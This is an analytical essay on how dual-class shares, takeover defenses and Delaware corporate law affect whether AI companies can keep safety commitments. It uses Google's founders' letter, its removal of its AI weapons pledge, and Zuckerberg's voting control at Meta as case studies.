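# Dual-class shares and takeover defenses as protection for an AI company's mission

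## How votes and boards decide who controls a listed company

A dual-class structure divides a company's stock into two or more classes with unequal voting rights. Usually the founders keep super-voting shares, often with ten votes each, and the public buys shares with one vote each. Takeover defenses are charter terms, bylaws and board measures that make it harder to buy a company or replace its board without the board's consent. Founders use both to raise money from the public without handing over control.

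Dual-class shares and takeover defenses are old devices that may now help AI companies keep their safety commitments. Several AI companies have made such commitments, meaning stated promises to limit, test or withhold AI systems for safety's sake. Keeping these promises can reduce revenue, and a company that lists its shares takes on owners who may care more about the revenue. Unequal votes can stop those owners from overturning the promises, but can also leave nobody able to hold the founders to them. The outcome depends on how votes turn into control, which is a matter of corporate law and simple arithmetic.

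### From shareholders to managers

Many large American companies take their corporate law from Delaware, wherever they do business. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state, and it sets out the classes of shares and their rights. The board ordinarily appoints the chief executive and can dismiss one. A shareholder who objects to the release of a new AI model therefore cannot order the managers to withdraw it, but can vote for different directors, who may then appoint different managers.

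The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter requires companies to hold an annual meeting to elect directors. If the board has not held the meeting within 30 days after the appointed date, any shareholder may ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order one. Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. The candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, unless the company has adopted a stricter rule.

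By default, a shareholder with just over half the votes can fill the whole board. If two rival slates of nine candidates compete for nine seats, a shareholder with 51% of the votes can elect all nine directors, and one with 49% may elect none. A company's charter can soften this by allowing cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate.

Delaware law also lets shareholders with a majority of the votes remove directors, with or without cause, so they do not always have to wait for the annual meeting. The main exception is a staggered board, where only some directors stand for election each year. Its members can be removed only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. Only the board and anyone the charter or bylaws authorize can call a special meeting, so a company can leave its shareholders with no way to call one.

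### Buying votes and winning them

Someone who wants to replace a board that will not cooperate can buy votes or persuade the people who hold them.

A buyer usually seeks control through a tender offer, which goes straight to the shareholders, whereas an ordinary merger needs the target board's approval. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, explains the procedure in its investor guide *Tender Offer*. The bidder offers every holder the same fixed price, usually above the market price, for a limited time, and each holder decides individually whether to sell. The bidder can also set a minimum number of shares. If it requires five million and holders tender only four million, it need not buy any. A bidder seeking control typically sets the minimum at a majority to avoid ending up with an expensive minority stake.

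Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, a cash offer must stay open for at least 20 business days. The law firm Dechert's *SEC Halves Minimum Tender Offer Period for Certain Fixed Cash Offers* (2026) describes an April 2026 order that cut the minimum to 10 business days for some all-cash offers. Third-party acquisitions qualify only if the deal is negotiated, so a hostile bidder must still keep its offer open for 20. In those four weeks, the target's board can look for another buyer, argue that the price is too low, or adopt a poison pill, a plan that heavily dilutes anyone who buys more than a set share of the stock without the board's consent. If the bid still succeeds, the bidder uses its new shares to elect its own directors, who choose the managers.

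In a proxy contest, the board and a challenger each try to persuade shareholders to let them cast their votes. Most shareholders of a listed company never attend its meetings and instead vote by proxy, which means authorizing someone else to vote for them. The SEC's *Universal Proxy* (2021) rule, in effect since January 2022, puts both sides' candidates on a single card. Shareholders can now choose candidates from both slates, which they could previously do only by voting in person. The rule also requires the challenger to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power, according to the law firm Labaton's *SEC's Universal Proxy Rules Benefit Shareholders*.

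A proxy contest costs far less than a takeover because the challenger can own a small stake and rely on the votes of pension funds and index funds that agree with it. It can also succeed without a vote, because directors who expect to lose may settle by giving the challenger a board seat or changing the disputed policy.

### The arithmetic of unequal votes

Both methods assume that a majority of the votes is there to be bought or won. A dual-class charter can remove that assumption.

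Let a founder hold a fraction *f* of all the company's shares, each with *k* votes, while every other share has one vote. For every share in existence, the founder has *kf* votes and everyone else together has 1 − *f*. The founder's part of the total is therefore

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

The founder has a majority when *kf* is greater than 1 − *f*, which rearranges to

*f* > 1 / (*k* + 1).

If each founder share carries one vote (*k* = 1), the threshold is 50%. It falls to one eleventh, or 9.1%, with ten votes per share and to 4.8% with twenty. If the public's shares carry no votes, the founder keeps control with a holding of any size.

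In this example, a founder who owns 51% of the company begins selling shares. Each ten-vote share becomes a one-vote share when it changes hands, as charters of this kind commonly provide.

| Founder's share of the stock | Founder's share of the votes | Gap, in percentage points | Votes relative to ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 91.2% | 40.2 | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 76.9% | 51.9 | 3.1 times |
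| 15% | 63.8% | 48.8 | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 | 5.3 times |
| 9% | 49.7% | 40.7 | 5.5 times |

When the founder's stake is down to 10% of the shares, the founder has sold four fifths of the original holding and can still outvote everyone else combined. A bidder who bought all the other shares, nine tenths of the company, would have 47.4% of the votes and could not replace any director. If the founder sells one more percentage point, the founder loses the majority but keeps 49.7% of the votes, enough to win nearly any vote in which some shareholders do not take part.

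A controller is a person or group able to decide shareholder votes alone. The gap between a controller's share of the votes and share of the economic ownership is called the wedge. As a founder sells stock, the wedge in percentage points widens until the founder owns about 24%, then narrows. The ratio of voting share to ownership share keeps growing as the founder sells, and it is probably the better guide to incentives. If a decision destroys $1 billion of the company's value, a founder who owns 51% of the stock bears $510 million of the loss, while a founder who owns 10% bears $100 million but can still decide the matter alone.

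Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, reject the critics' complaint, which they illustrate with a controller who sells down from 51% to 25% and then has less reason to care what the company wastes. They argue that the danger Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described in their 1932 book on the modern corporation came from scattered ownership, which let a hired executive with no stock run the company unchecked by its millions of powerless shareholders. A controlling shareholder, in their view, provides the missing check. This argument works well when the controller supervises hired managers, but it is weaker when the controller is also the chief executive and so supervises themselves.

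The wedge between a controller's voting power and share of the profits can support or undermine a safety commitment. If a controlling founder owns 10% of the company, delaying a product for further testing costs the founder only a tenth of the lost profit, so a founder who believes in the delay can afford it more easily than a sole owner could. The founder also bears only a tenth of the profit lost by pursuing anything else they might prefer, including dropping the tests to win a race for prestige.

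In real companies, other holders of super-voting shares and sales of new stock complicate the formula. Other early investors often hold super-voting shares. Suppose ten-vote shares make up 20% of a company's stock and the founder owns half of them. The founder has 10% of the stock but only 35.7% of the votes. If the other early holders then sell, and their shares convert to one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes rises to 52.6% even though the founder buys no stock. Selling new one-vote shares reduces the founder's share of the votes. If a founder owns 15% of the stock and holds all the ten-vote shares, and the company increases its share count by half to pay for data centers, the founder's stake falls to 10% of the stock and from 63.8% to 52.6% of the votes.

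### What the exchanges waive for a controlled company

Stock exchanges have their own rules about boards, meant to keep managers from supervising themselves. A company with a controlling shareholder may skip several of these rules.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) treats a company as controlled if an individual, a group or another company has more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. Nasdaq, the other main American exchange, uses the same test. Because the test measures voting power, a founder who owns 10% of the stock in ten-vote shares qualifies. Founders who each fall short may qualify as a group, but the NYSE has looked for members who share voting power and actually vote as a block, and signing a joint filing may not be enough.

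Both exchanges exempt a controlled company from three requirements. It does not need a majority of independent directors, meaning directors whom the board has found to have no material relationship with the company. It also does not need a committee of independent directors to nominate new directors, or one to set executives' pay. A company can choose whether to use the exemption, but must disclose it if it does.

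The company must still have an audit committee of at least three directors, all independent, with a phase-in for newly listed companies. The committee oversees the company's accounts and outside auditors. It must also maintain a confidential channel for employees' complaints about questionable accounting and auditing, but the channel isn't required to cover other concerns, so an engineer worried about an AI system's safety tests would need another route. A controller with a majority of the votes ordinarily elects the committee's members along with the rest of the board.

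SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026 and listed on Nasdaq in June, uses the exemption. According to the National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026), Musk holds 85.1% of the votes, and the company claims controlled status, so it needs no independent committee to decide his pay. A challenger in a proxy contest must solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. SpaceX's other shareholders together hold only 14.9%, so a challenger would have to solicit Musk's votes against his own board.

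Controlled status ends when the controller's votes fall to 50% or below. On the NYSE, the company must then immediately have at least one independent member on each of its nominating and pay committees. Within 90 days, a majority of each committee must be independent, and within a year, all members of both committees and a majority of the board must be. A founder's sale of a few shares can therefore change who sits on the board months later, even if no outsider has bid for the company or run a candidate.

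### Three places for a safety commitment

Who controls the board matters to a safety commitment only as far as the board can change the commitment, which depends on where the company has written it.

An AI company's mission commitment can be as simple as a policy on how the company will test its models and when it will hold one back. Such a policy is part of the business that the board manages, so whoever controls the board controls the policy. Management can rewrite it in an afternoon without asking shareholders. Publishing the policy may make weakening it embarrassing, but does not give shareholders a vote on the change.

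A term in the charter is harder to change. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board must first adopt a resolution declaring the change advisable, and the holders of a majority of all outstanding votes must then approve it. Shareholders cannot start the process themselves, according to *DGCL Sec. 242* in the legal textbook Open Casebook.

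A charter amendment needs a majority of all outstanding votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 70% of the votes take part in a meeting, the amendment needs 71.4% of the votes cast. This would make a safety term in the charter fairly hard to change in a company without a controller. But a founder above the 9.1% threshold could change it easily, because they have a majority of the votes alone and elect the board that proposes the amendment.

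One way to protect a charter term from a controller is to require a larger majority to change it. Under Delaware law, only that same majority can repeal the requirement. Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one. If the charter requires two thirds of the votes, the founder needs at least 16.7% of the stock to change the term alone, but can block a change with anything above 4.8%. A two-thirds rule therefore does much more to help a founder defend a commitment than to stop a founder with a large stake from deleting it.

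A company can also give an outside body its own class of stock. The charter can let that class elect one or more directors, and a change that harms the class's special rights needs the class's separate consent. Ordinary public shareholders are unlikely to have the same protection, because Delaware courts have read the right to a separate class vote narrowly. In 2022, the board of Fox, a dual-class media company, proposed to shield its officers from some damages claims, and the holders of its voting shares approved. Holders of the non-voting shares argued that they were losing a right to sue and were entitled to a separate vote. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the right to sue was not a special right of their class. Changing a charter clause about testing AI systems would presumably not require a separate class vote either, since the clause concerns the company as a whole.

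The third place is an agreement that an outsider can enforce, such as a contract with a government agency, a customer or a nonprofit organization. Neither the board nor the shareholders can vote to release the company from such a contract, so the other party has to consent or a court has to excuse the company. The contract ordinarily stays in force even if a buyer acquires all the shares. But a vague promise, such as one to act "responsibly", gives a judge little to enforce, and an outsider who depends on the company's goodwill may never sue.

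Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the public benefits named in its charter. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so the corporate form alone is not enough to protect a company's mission.

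### Four tests

Four events can show whether an arrangement protects a safety commitment after a company goes public. They differ in who wants a change and whether that person needs anyone else's votes.

A hostile bidder might be a competitor that wants the models without the restrictions on them. To survive the bid, a commitment needs a controller who refuses to sell, a defense that holds for long enough, or a legal form that binds the new owner too. A founder's voting majority is about as strong a barrier as corporate law provides, but the founder may accept a good offer.

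Shareholder pressure comes from owners who don't want to buy the company. They may want an earlier release, a smaller safety budget or a new chief executive. They can threaten a proxy contest, in which they ask other shareholders to vote against the board, but they can't win one against a holder of most of the votes. Even then, they can apply weaker pressure by selling, which lowers the value of the stock the company uses to pay its staff, and new investors can decline to buy when the company needs money. A fair test has to consider both of these pressures as well as votes.

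Founders may die, retire, quarrel and leave, or gradually sell their shares. The charter determines what then happens to their votes. If their shares lose the extra votes, the company becomes open to takeover bids and proxy contests, perhaps within a day. If the shares pass to heirs with the votes intact, control goes to people who may never have made the founders' promise. Some charters include a sunset clause, which ends super-voting rights after a set time or event. The useful evidence is the charter's terms on transfer and death, the founders' ages, and how close their stake is to the 9.1% line.

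The last event is a change of mind by the people in control, which requires no outsider to buy a share or win a vote. They may come to think the commitment is mistaken, or too expensive while competitors ignore it. If the commitment is a policy, they can have management rewrite it. If it is an ordinary charter term and they hold a majority of the votes, they can amend it through a board they elected. Super-voting shares don't protect against this, because they make the change easy. Only someone whose consent the controllers need can stop them: the holder of a separate class of stock, enough other shareholders to block a supermajority vote, or the other party to an enforceable agreement.

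## Google: the 2004 founders' letter and what followed

When Google went public in August 2004, it gave insiders shares with ten votes each, a structure many technology founders have since copied. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, justified their extra votes by appealing to the company's mission, and they still hold a majority of the votes. Google has been a founder-controlled public company for longer than any other AI developer.

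### The letter

In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, included in the prospectus, Page gave future shareholders three reasons for unequal votes. The first was that outside pressure tempts companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly forecasts. Google would therefore issue no earnings guidance and would fund projects with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars, though Page expected most projects to show some benefit within a year or two. The second reason was independence, since Google straddled media and technology, two industries with a history of attempted hostile takeovers. The third was the mission. Page argued that a healthy society needs free and unbiased access to good information, that this gave Google "a responsibility to the world", and that the dual-class structure "helps ensure that this responsibility is met". This is an early version of the argument that founders'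 votes can protect an AI company's mission.

Larry Page's models were The New York Times Company, The Washington Post Company and Dow Jones, which published The Wall Street Journal. Dual-class shares had let these companies concentrate on serious news despite uneven quarterly results. Two of the three papers later changed owners. In 2007, the Bancroft family, which held most of the votes in Dow Jones, first resisted Rupert Murdoch's $5 billion offer, but enough members eventually accepted it for the sale to go through. In 2013, The Washington Post Company, under the Graham family's control, sold its newspaper to Jeff Bezos. Dual-class shares protected both papers from hostile takeovers but did not prevent the controlling families from selling.

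The Class A shares Google sold to the public carried one vote each, and Class B shares carried ten. After the offering, Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, would have 37.6% of the votes, so the two founders started without a majority. Executives and directors as a group would have 61.4%. Page warned that the founders' control would probably grow "as Google shares change hands", because Class B shares normally convert to Class A when sold. By 2013, Page and Brin had 56.1% of the votes with about 15% of the stock, according to *Protecting Public Shareholders* (Lee, 2015).

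In the letter's best-known passage, titled "Don't be evil", Page wrote that doing good would benefit shareholders in the long run, "even if we forgo some short term gains". The specific commitments are narrower than the title suggests and concern search. Google would keep its results unbiased, take no payment for including or ranking sites, and label its advertisements. The letter has no promise about weapons, surveillance or AI. It gave nobody a right to enforce the slogan, and Google did not write the slogan into its charter.

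Page told investors plainly that they would share fully in Google's profits but have "little ability to influence its strategic decisions". He conceded that studies disagreed about whether dual-class structures hurt share prices, that some investors would fear the founders might serve themselves, and that the intended benefits might never arrive. He called buying the stock a "potentially risky long term bet on the team, especially Sergey and me". The journalist John Battelle, in Battelle Media's *Now That The Other Shoe Has Dropped* (2004), thought the letter bordered on hubris and wrote that high-minded claims to reinvent business rarely come to pass. But the letter accurately described the bargain, in which investors trusted two people's judgment without the votes to correct it.

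### Stock without votes

By 2012, the founders' voting majority was shrinking because Google paid employees and bought other businesses partly with new Class A shares, which carried votes. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2012, Page and Brin proposed nonvoting Class C stock. Shareholders would receive one Class C share for each share they held, and Google could then use Class C stock for pay and acquisitions. The founders saw "no particular urgency" for the change. David Drummond, the chief legal officer, told shareholders that he expected the proposal to pass, since Page, Brin and Schmidt supported it and controlled most of the votes.

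Without a restriction, the plan would have let the founders sell about half their stake without losing any votes. A founder with 100 Class B shares would receive 100 Class C shares worth about the same, and could have sold them all. A committee of independent directors negotiated a limit, which Google called "stapling", that requires a founder who sells a Class C share to also sell a Class B share or convert one to Class A. The restriction ends if the founders' combined votes fall below 34%.

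Lee reports that 85.3% of Class A shareholders voted against the plan in June 2012. It passed on the founders' votes. The Brockton Retirement Board (a Massachusetts pension fund) and another shareholder had already sued, calling the plan a "thinly veiled attempt" to entrench the founders. Google replied that founder control shielded management from short-term pressure and had served every shareholder well. The defense's economic expert, Daniel Fischel, found that the evidence did not support the plaintiffs, according to *Google Inc. Class C Shareholder Litigation* (2013), a case note by his consultancy, Compass Lexecon. The parties settled two days before the trial was due to start, as the plaintiffs' law firm, Block & Leviton (2013), announced.

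Leo Strine, who then headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved the settlement in October 2013. *Settlement approved in Google stock split lawsuit (Update)* (Associated Press, 2013) quoted him telling the plaintiffs' lawyer that the founders were making "no economic sacrifice". He also pointed out that the plaintiffs might have lost at trial and that Google had been an astonishing success.

The settlement made stapling harder to waive. A committee of independent directors now has to recommend a waiver, the board has to approve it unanimously, and Google has to wait 30 days so that shareholders can go to court. Google also agreed to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded at least 1% below Class A shares on average over the first year. The compensation would rise in steps, from a fifth of the gap at 1% to all of it at 5%.

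Associated Press' *Stock split could cost Google over $500 million* (2015) put the possible payment at $7.5 billion. Google owed far less. It paid 0.0027455 of a Class C share for each one held, according to DTC's *Important Notice* (2015), which implies an average price gap of about 1.4% between the voting Class A shares and the non-voting Class C shares. The gap was still only about 1% in June 2026. Investors have little reason to pay more for votes that cannot decide anything, so the gap is a poor measure of what control is worth to the founders.

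Lee's main objection is that the settlement did not address the largest harm. Without Class C stock, issuing voting shares for ordinary pay and acquisitions would have diluted the founders' votes until the public controlled Google. Stapling limits the founders' own sales but does not replace that dilution. He suspects that Strine had little choice, because a Delaware precedent, *Williams v. Geier*, limits what a court can do when a controller votes such a change through. Anyone relying on a founder's voting terms at a listing therefore faces the risk that the founder may be able to extend them later, even if nearly every other shareholder objects.

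### The founders' position in 2026

Google reorganized in 2015 under a holding company, Alphabet, which took over the three classes of stock. Page had 27.4% of the votes in April 2026 and Brin had 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they had 52.7%.

Page and Brin together own about 12.4% of the company if Page, like Brin, holds about as many Class C shares as Class B shares. This is an estimate because the proxy statement omits Class C shares. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* lists 5,438 million of them, which brings the total to about 12.1 billion shares of all classes. FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026) reports that Brin held about 359.8 million Class C shares in February 2026, almost the same as his number of Class B shares.

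| | Founders' share of the votes | Founders' share of the stock | Votes relative to ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 56.1% | about 15% | 3.7 times |
| 2026 | 52.7% | about 12.4% (estimate) | 4.3 times |

Alphabet can now raise large sums without threatening this majority. In June 2026 it offered $18 billion of stock to the public, split about equally between Class A and Class C, partly to pay for AI infrastructure. According to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), Class B would hold 58.83% of the votes after the sale, down only a tenth of a percentage point. Based on the April share count, Alphabet could issue about 780 million more Class A shares, worth about $280 billion at June prices, before Page and Brin lost their majority. Issuing Class C shares would not reduce their voting power, because those shares carry no votes.

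Other shareholders keep asking for one vote per share. Their proposal won 31% of the votes cast for or against it in 2023, based on the figures in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and about the same share in 2026. The investors behind it calculate that 98% of the Class A votes not held by insiders supported it in 2025. Alphabet's board answers that the current share structure insulates the company from short-term pressure and lets it pursue large projects such as its AI work.

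Page was comfortably re-elected in 2025, with 10.12 billion votes in favor and 2.38 billion against, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*. Class B shares carry about 8.4 billion votes on the 2026 count. If all of them backed him, most of the Class A votes cast went against him.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google's first formal limits on AI followed protests by its employees. In 2017 the company began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. After the contract became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology", and some employees resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and Pichai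 published the company's AI Principles.

The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Page and Brin were then running Alphabet and could have overruled Pichai. The New York Times reported in May 2018 that Brin had told staff it was better for peace if armed forces worked with international companies like Google, and not only with nationalistic defense contractors. The pledge looks like a concession that managers made to employees they could not easily replace, and that the founders accepted. Outside shareholders did not force it, and their lack of power may have made it easier, because Pichai could turn down defense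 revenue without fearing a proxy contest. This is the best evidence in Google's history for Page's 2004 argument. But the pledge was company policy, and no charter term or outside party enforced it.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, sought stronger protections. They reportedly obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a form used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

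Google ended the talks that spring. The Journal reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would instead oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023, Google merged the lab with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

Google had a commercial reason to refuse. It had paid for the laboratory and covered its losses for years, and it might have lost the results if the laboratory became independent. The talks failed even though no shareholder vote stood in the way and Page and Brin had the votes to insist on a deal or install a board that would make one. A separate legal body with real powers might have survived a change of mind at Google, because Google would have needed that body's consent. The promise made at the acquisition had no such protection. In August 2024, Time reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had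 signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organizations.

### The pledge removed

On February 4, 2025, Google published new AI Principles without the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a company blog post that described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They called on companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". In place of the list, Google promised human oversight, due diligence, and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

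Human Rights Watch replied that a company leading the industry had abandoned its own red lines when responsible leadership mattered most, and that the episode showed why voluntary principles cannot replace enforceable law. Google's old principles already allowed a good deal of military work. Its argument that some military work is good, which many critics of the change could accept, therefore does not explain why it needed to drop the specific limits on weapons and surveillance. The new wording leaves Google's managers to judge each contract, and an outsider would find it hard to show that they had broken the principles.

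Military use of Google's models grew quickly afterward. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal AI service built on Google's Gemini models. The service had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the military use Gemini for classified work. According to a Kyodo report republished by Sina as *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), the deal covers lawful military purposes but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Those limits are narrower than the ones Google dropped. The 2018 pledge covered weapons with or without a human operator, and its surveillance clause protected people of every nationality. A contract may bind Google more tightly than a policy, but Google and the Pentagon are the only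 parties to this one and can presumably change it by agreement.

Employees objected again. A director at Google (a management rank, not a seat on Alphabet's board) resigned over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). The researcher Alex Turner had campaigned against the deal from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, that his proposed framework of red lines for government contracts was never evaluated, and that Hassabis maintained afterward that the AI principles "haven't changed". More employees left in the autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, but Google kept the agreements.

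In 2018, a similar protest had persuaded Google within three months not to renew a contract. Competition is one likely reason for the difference. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in August 2026. The military would therefore have had other suppliers if Google had refused.

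No shareholder vote forced any of these changes. The shareholders who submitted proposals on AI in 2026 mostly wanted more caution. They asked for stronger board oversight of AI, a report on AI-generated misinformation, and a report on how Google oversees its use of data. The board opposed all three, arguing that its existing committees were adequate and that its members' technical expertise made "prescriptive mandates" unnecessary. All three failed, as did the seven other shareholder proposals.

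The letter had warned that impatient shareholders could force the company to give up its principles, but in this case management gave them up while the founders held enough votes to replace the board. Equal votes would not necessarily have saved the pledge, since large investment funds might well have welcomed the revenue from military sales. Microsoft, which has a single class of stock and no controlling founder, also sells to the military.

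### Google and the four tests

A hostile bidder would fail, because buying every share that Page and Brin do not own would give it only 47.3% of the votes. The charter also weakens the founders' incentive to sell. A term added with the Class C stock entitles every class to the same price per share in a change of control, so Page and Brin cannot collect the premium for extra votes that controlling families at other companies have sometimes received. They could still accept a good offer for the whole company, as the Bancrofts did.

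Shareholder pressure has failed at every vote so far, but pressure through the capital markets may grow. In 2004, Page wrote that Google had enough cash to fund its business, and that this gave it the flexibility to put long-term earnings first. In 2026, Google was selling stock, including $10 billion worth to Berkshire Hathaway, to help pay for data centers, so investors' willingness to buy matters more than it did in 2004.

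In December 2019, Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive and Brin as its president, and Pichai took over. The founders stayed on the board and kept their ten-vote shares, because the extra votes do not depend on holding a job at the company. Since then, Alphabet has had the arrangement that defenders of founder control recommend, in which a hired chief executive answers to large shareholders that are hard to ignore. The managers dropped the weapons pledge under that arrangement, and neither founder is known to have objected.

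Control is less secure against a second departure, because neither founder alone has a majority of the votes. If Brin converted his Class B shares to Class A, Page would have about 35.5% of the votes, and a proxy contest would become possible for the first time. The founders are in their early fifties, so that may be decades away, but a quarrel or a large sale could make it happen sooner.

Google has no protection against the people in control changing their minds. The AI Principles were a policy, so managers could replace them with a blog post as long as the founders didn't intervene. DeepMind's proposal was the only serious attempt to give someone else a say, and Google rejected it four years before removing the pledge.

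## Meta and Snap: control held by one or two founders

Page and Brin can outvote Alphabet's other shareholders only if they vote together. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook (now Meta) in 2004 and still runs it, has a majority of the votes by himself. He made a public commitment about AI and then backed away from it, and nobody could stop him. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, sold the public shares with no votes when it listed in 2017.

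### Zuckerberg's majority

Meta's Class A shares, which the public owns, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. In April 2026, Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares and 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Based on the share counts in the same document, his economic stake was about 13.5%. His share of the votes was 4.5 times his share of the stock, slightly more than the ratio for Page and Brin combined.

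Mark Zuckerberg could sell about 110 million Meta shares, almost a third of his holding, before losing his majority of the votes. If he sold none, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, nearly half its current share count, before he lost that majority.

Meta's board is formally more independent than it has to be. A controlled company may fill its board with insiders, but eleven of Meta's twelve directors meet Nasdaq's independence test, and only independent directors sit on its committees. These directors still need Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board. The investment firm NorthStar Asset Management objects in its *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Opposition Statement* (2026) that they serve at the discretion of a controller whom nobody can vote out.

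### What the outside shareholders want

For 12 years in a row, NorthStar has asked Meta's shareholders to support equal votes per share. Its proposal would have the board phase out the ten-vote shares, perhaps over seven years. In May 2026 it won 26.5% of the votes cast for or against, based on the counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

Meta does not publish results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how shareholders other than Zuckerberg voted. *Meta AGM Results*, from the newsletter corpgov, subtracted his 3.42 billion votes from the 3.65 billion against the proposal and found that 85.2% of all other votes supported it. This assumes he voted every share with the board, which is nearly certain because the Class A shares at the meeting could not have supplied most of the votes against. The proposal's supporters put outside support at 84% in 2024, according to PRI's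 *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and at 88% in 2025.

The same subtraction gives very different results for proposals about safety and human rights.

| Shareholder proposal, May 2026 | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes for every share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
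| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Child safety in executives' pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Outside shareholders want the power to overrule Zuckerberg, but most did not support any of the last four proposals in the table, and none of the four would have passed if every share had equal votes. Some shareholders may have disliked a proposal's wording or sponsor, and a report is a weak remedy in any case. The child safety proposal had the least outside support in the table, even though two juries had found against Meta over harm to young users only two months earlier, one of them awarding $375 million.

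Meta's board replies that the share structure lets managers concentrate on the mission and the long term. It also cites studies finding that unequal votes do not hurt performance.

### The non-voting stock that Zuckerberg gave up

In April 2016, Facebook proposed a class of non-voting stock, Class C, much like Google's. Shareholders would receive two Class C shares for each share they held. A few months earlier, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. Selling Class C shares would have let him fund this pledge without losing votes.

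The plan passed in June 2016 on Zuckerberg's votes, and shareholders sued in Delaware. Their lawyers found that Marc Andreessen, one of three directors negotiating with Zuckerberg on behalf of the other shareholders, had been texting him advice during the talks. In September 2017, days before he was due to testify, Zuckerberg dropped the plan. He said Facebook's share price had risen so far that he could fund his giving for at least 20 years and keep control without new stock.

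Google's shareholders had settled a similar case for limits on the founders' sales, while Facebook's got rid of the whole plan, including the Class C shares, so Zuckerberg still gives up votes whenever he sells. But shareholders also lost the proposed charter's sunset clause, which would have ended his extra votes, with some exceptions, after he stopped leading the company. Facebook had presented this clause as a guarantee that it would not remain under a founder's control once the founder had left.

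### Virtual reality and the collapse of 2022

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 because Zuckerberg expected people to spend much of their lives in a "metaverse" of connected virtual worlds. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, lost $13.7 billion in 2022. Advertising revenue was shrinking at the same time, and Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value over the year.

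In October, the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter asking Meta to cut its staff costs by a fifth, reduce its capital spending, and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Two days later, Meta forecast that Reality Labs would lose significantly more in 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. This would have been a good moment for a proxy contest at a company without a controlling shareholder, but at Meta, Altimeter could only try to persuade the founder who held control.

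Zuckerberg did respond to the falling price. In November he laid off 11,000 people, 13% of the staff, and he later declared 2023 a "year of efficiency". But he kept paying for virtual reality, and Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion in 2023. Meta's shares almost tripled that year, mostly because advertising recovered and costs fell.

Altimeter was partly wrong, because the capital spending it wanted to cut included computer chips for AI. Zuckerberg later said that Meta had ordered extra chips in 2022 to improve its video recommendations, and that the chips helped it train large language models. A board under pressure from investors might well have canceled the order.

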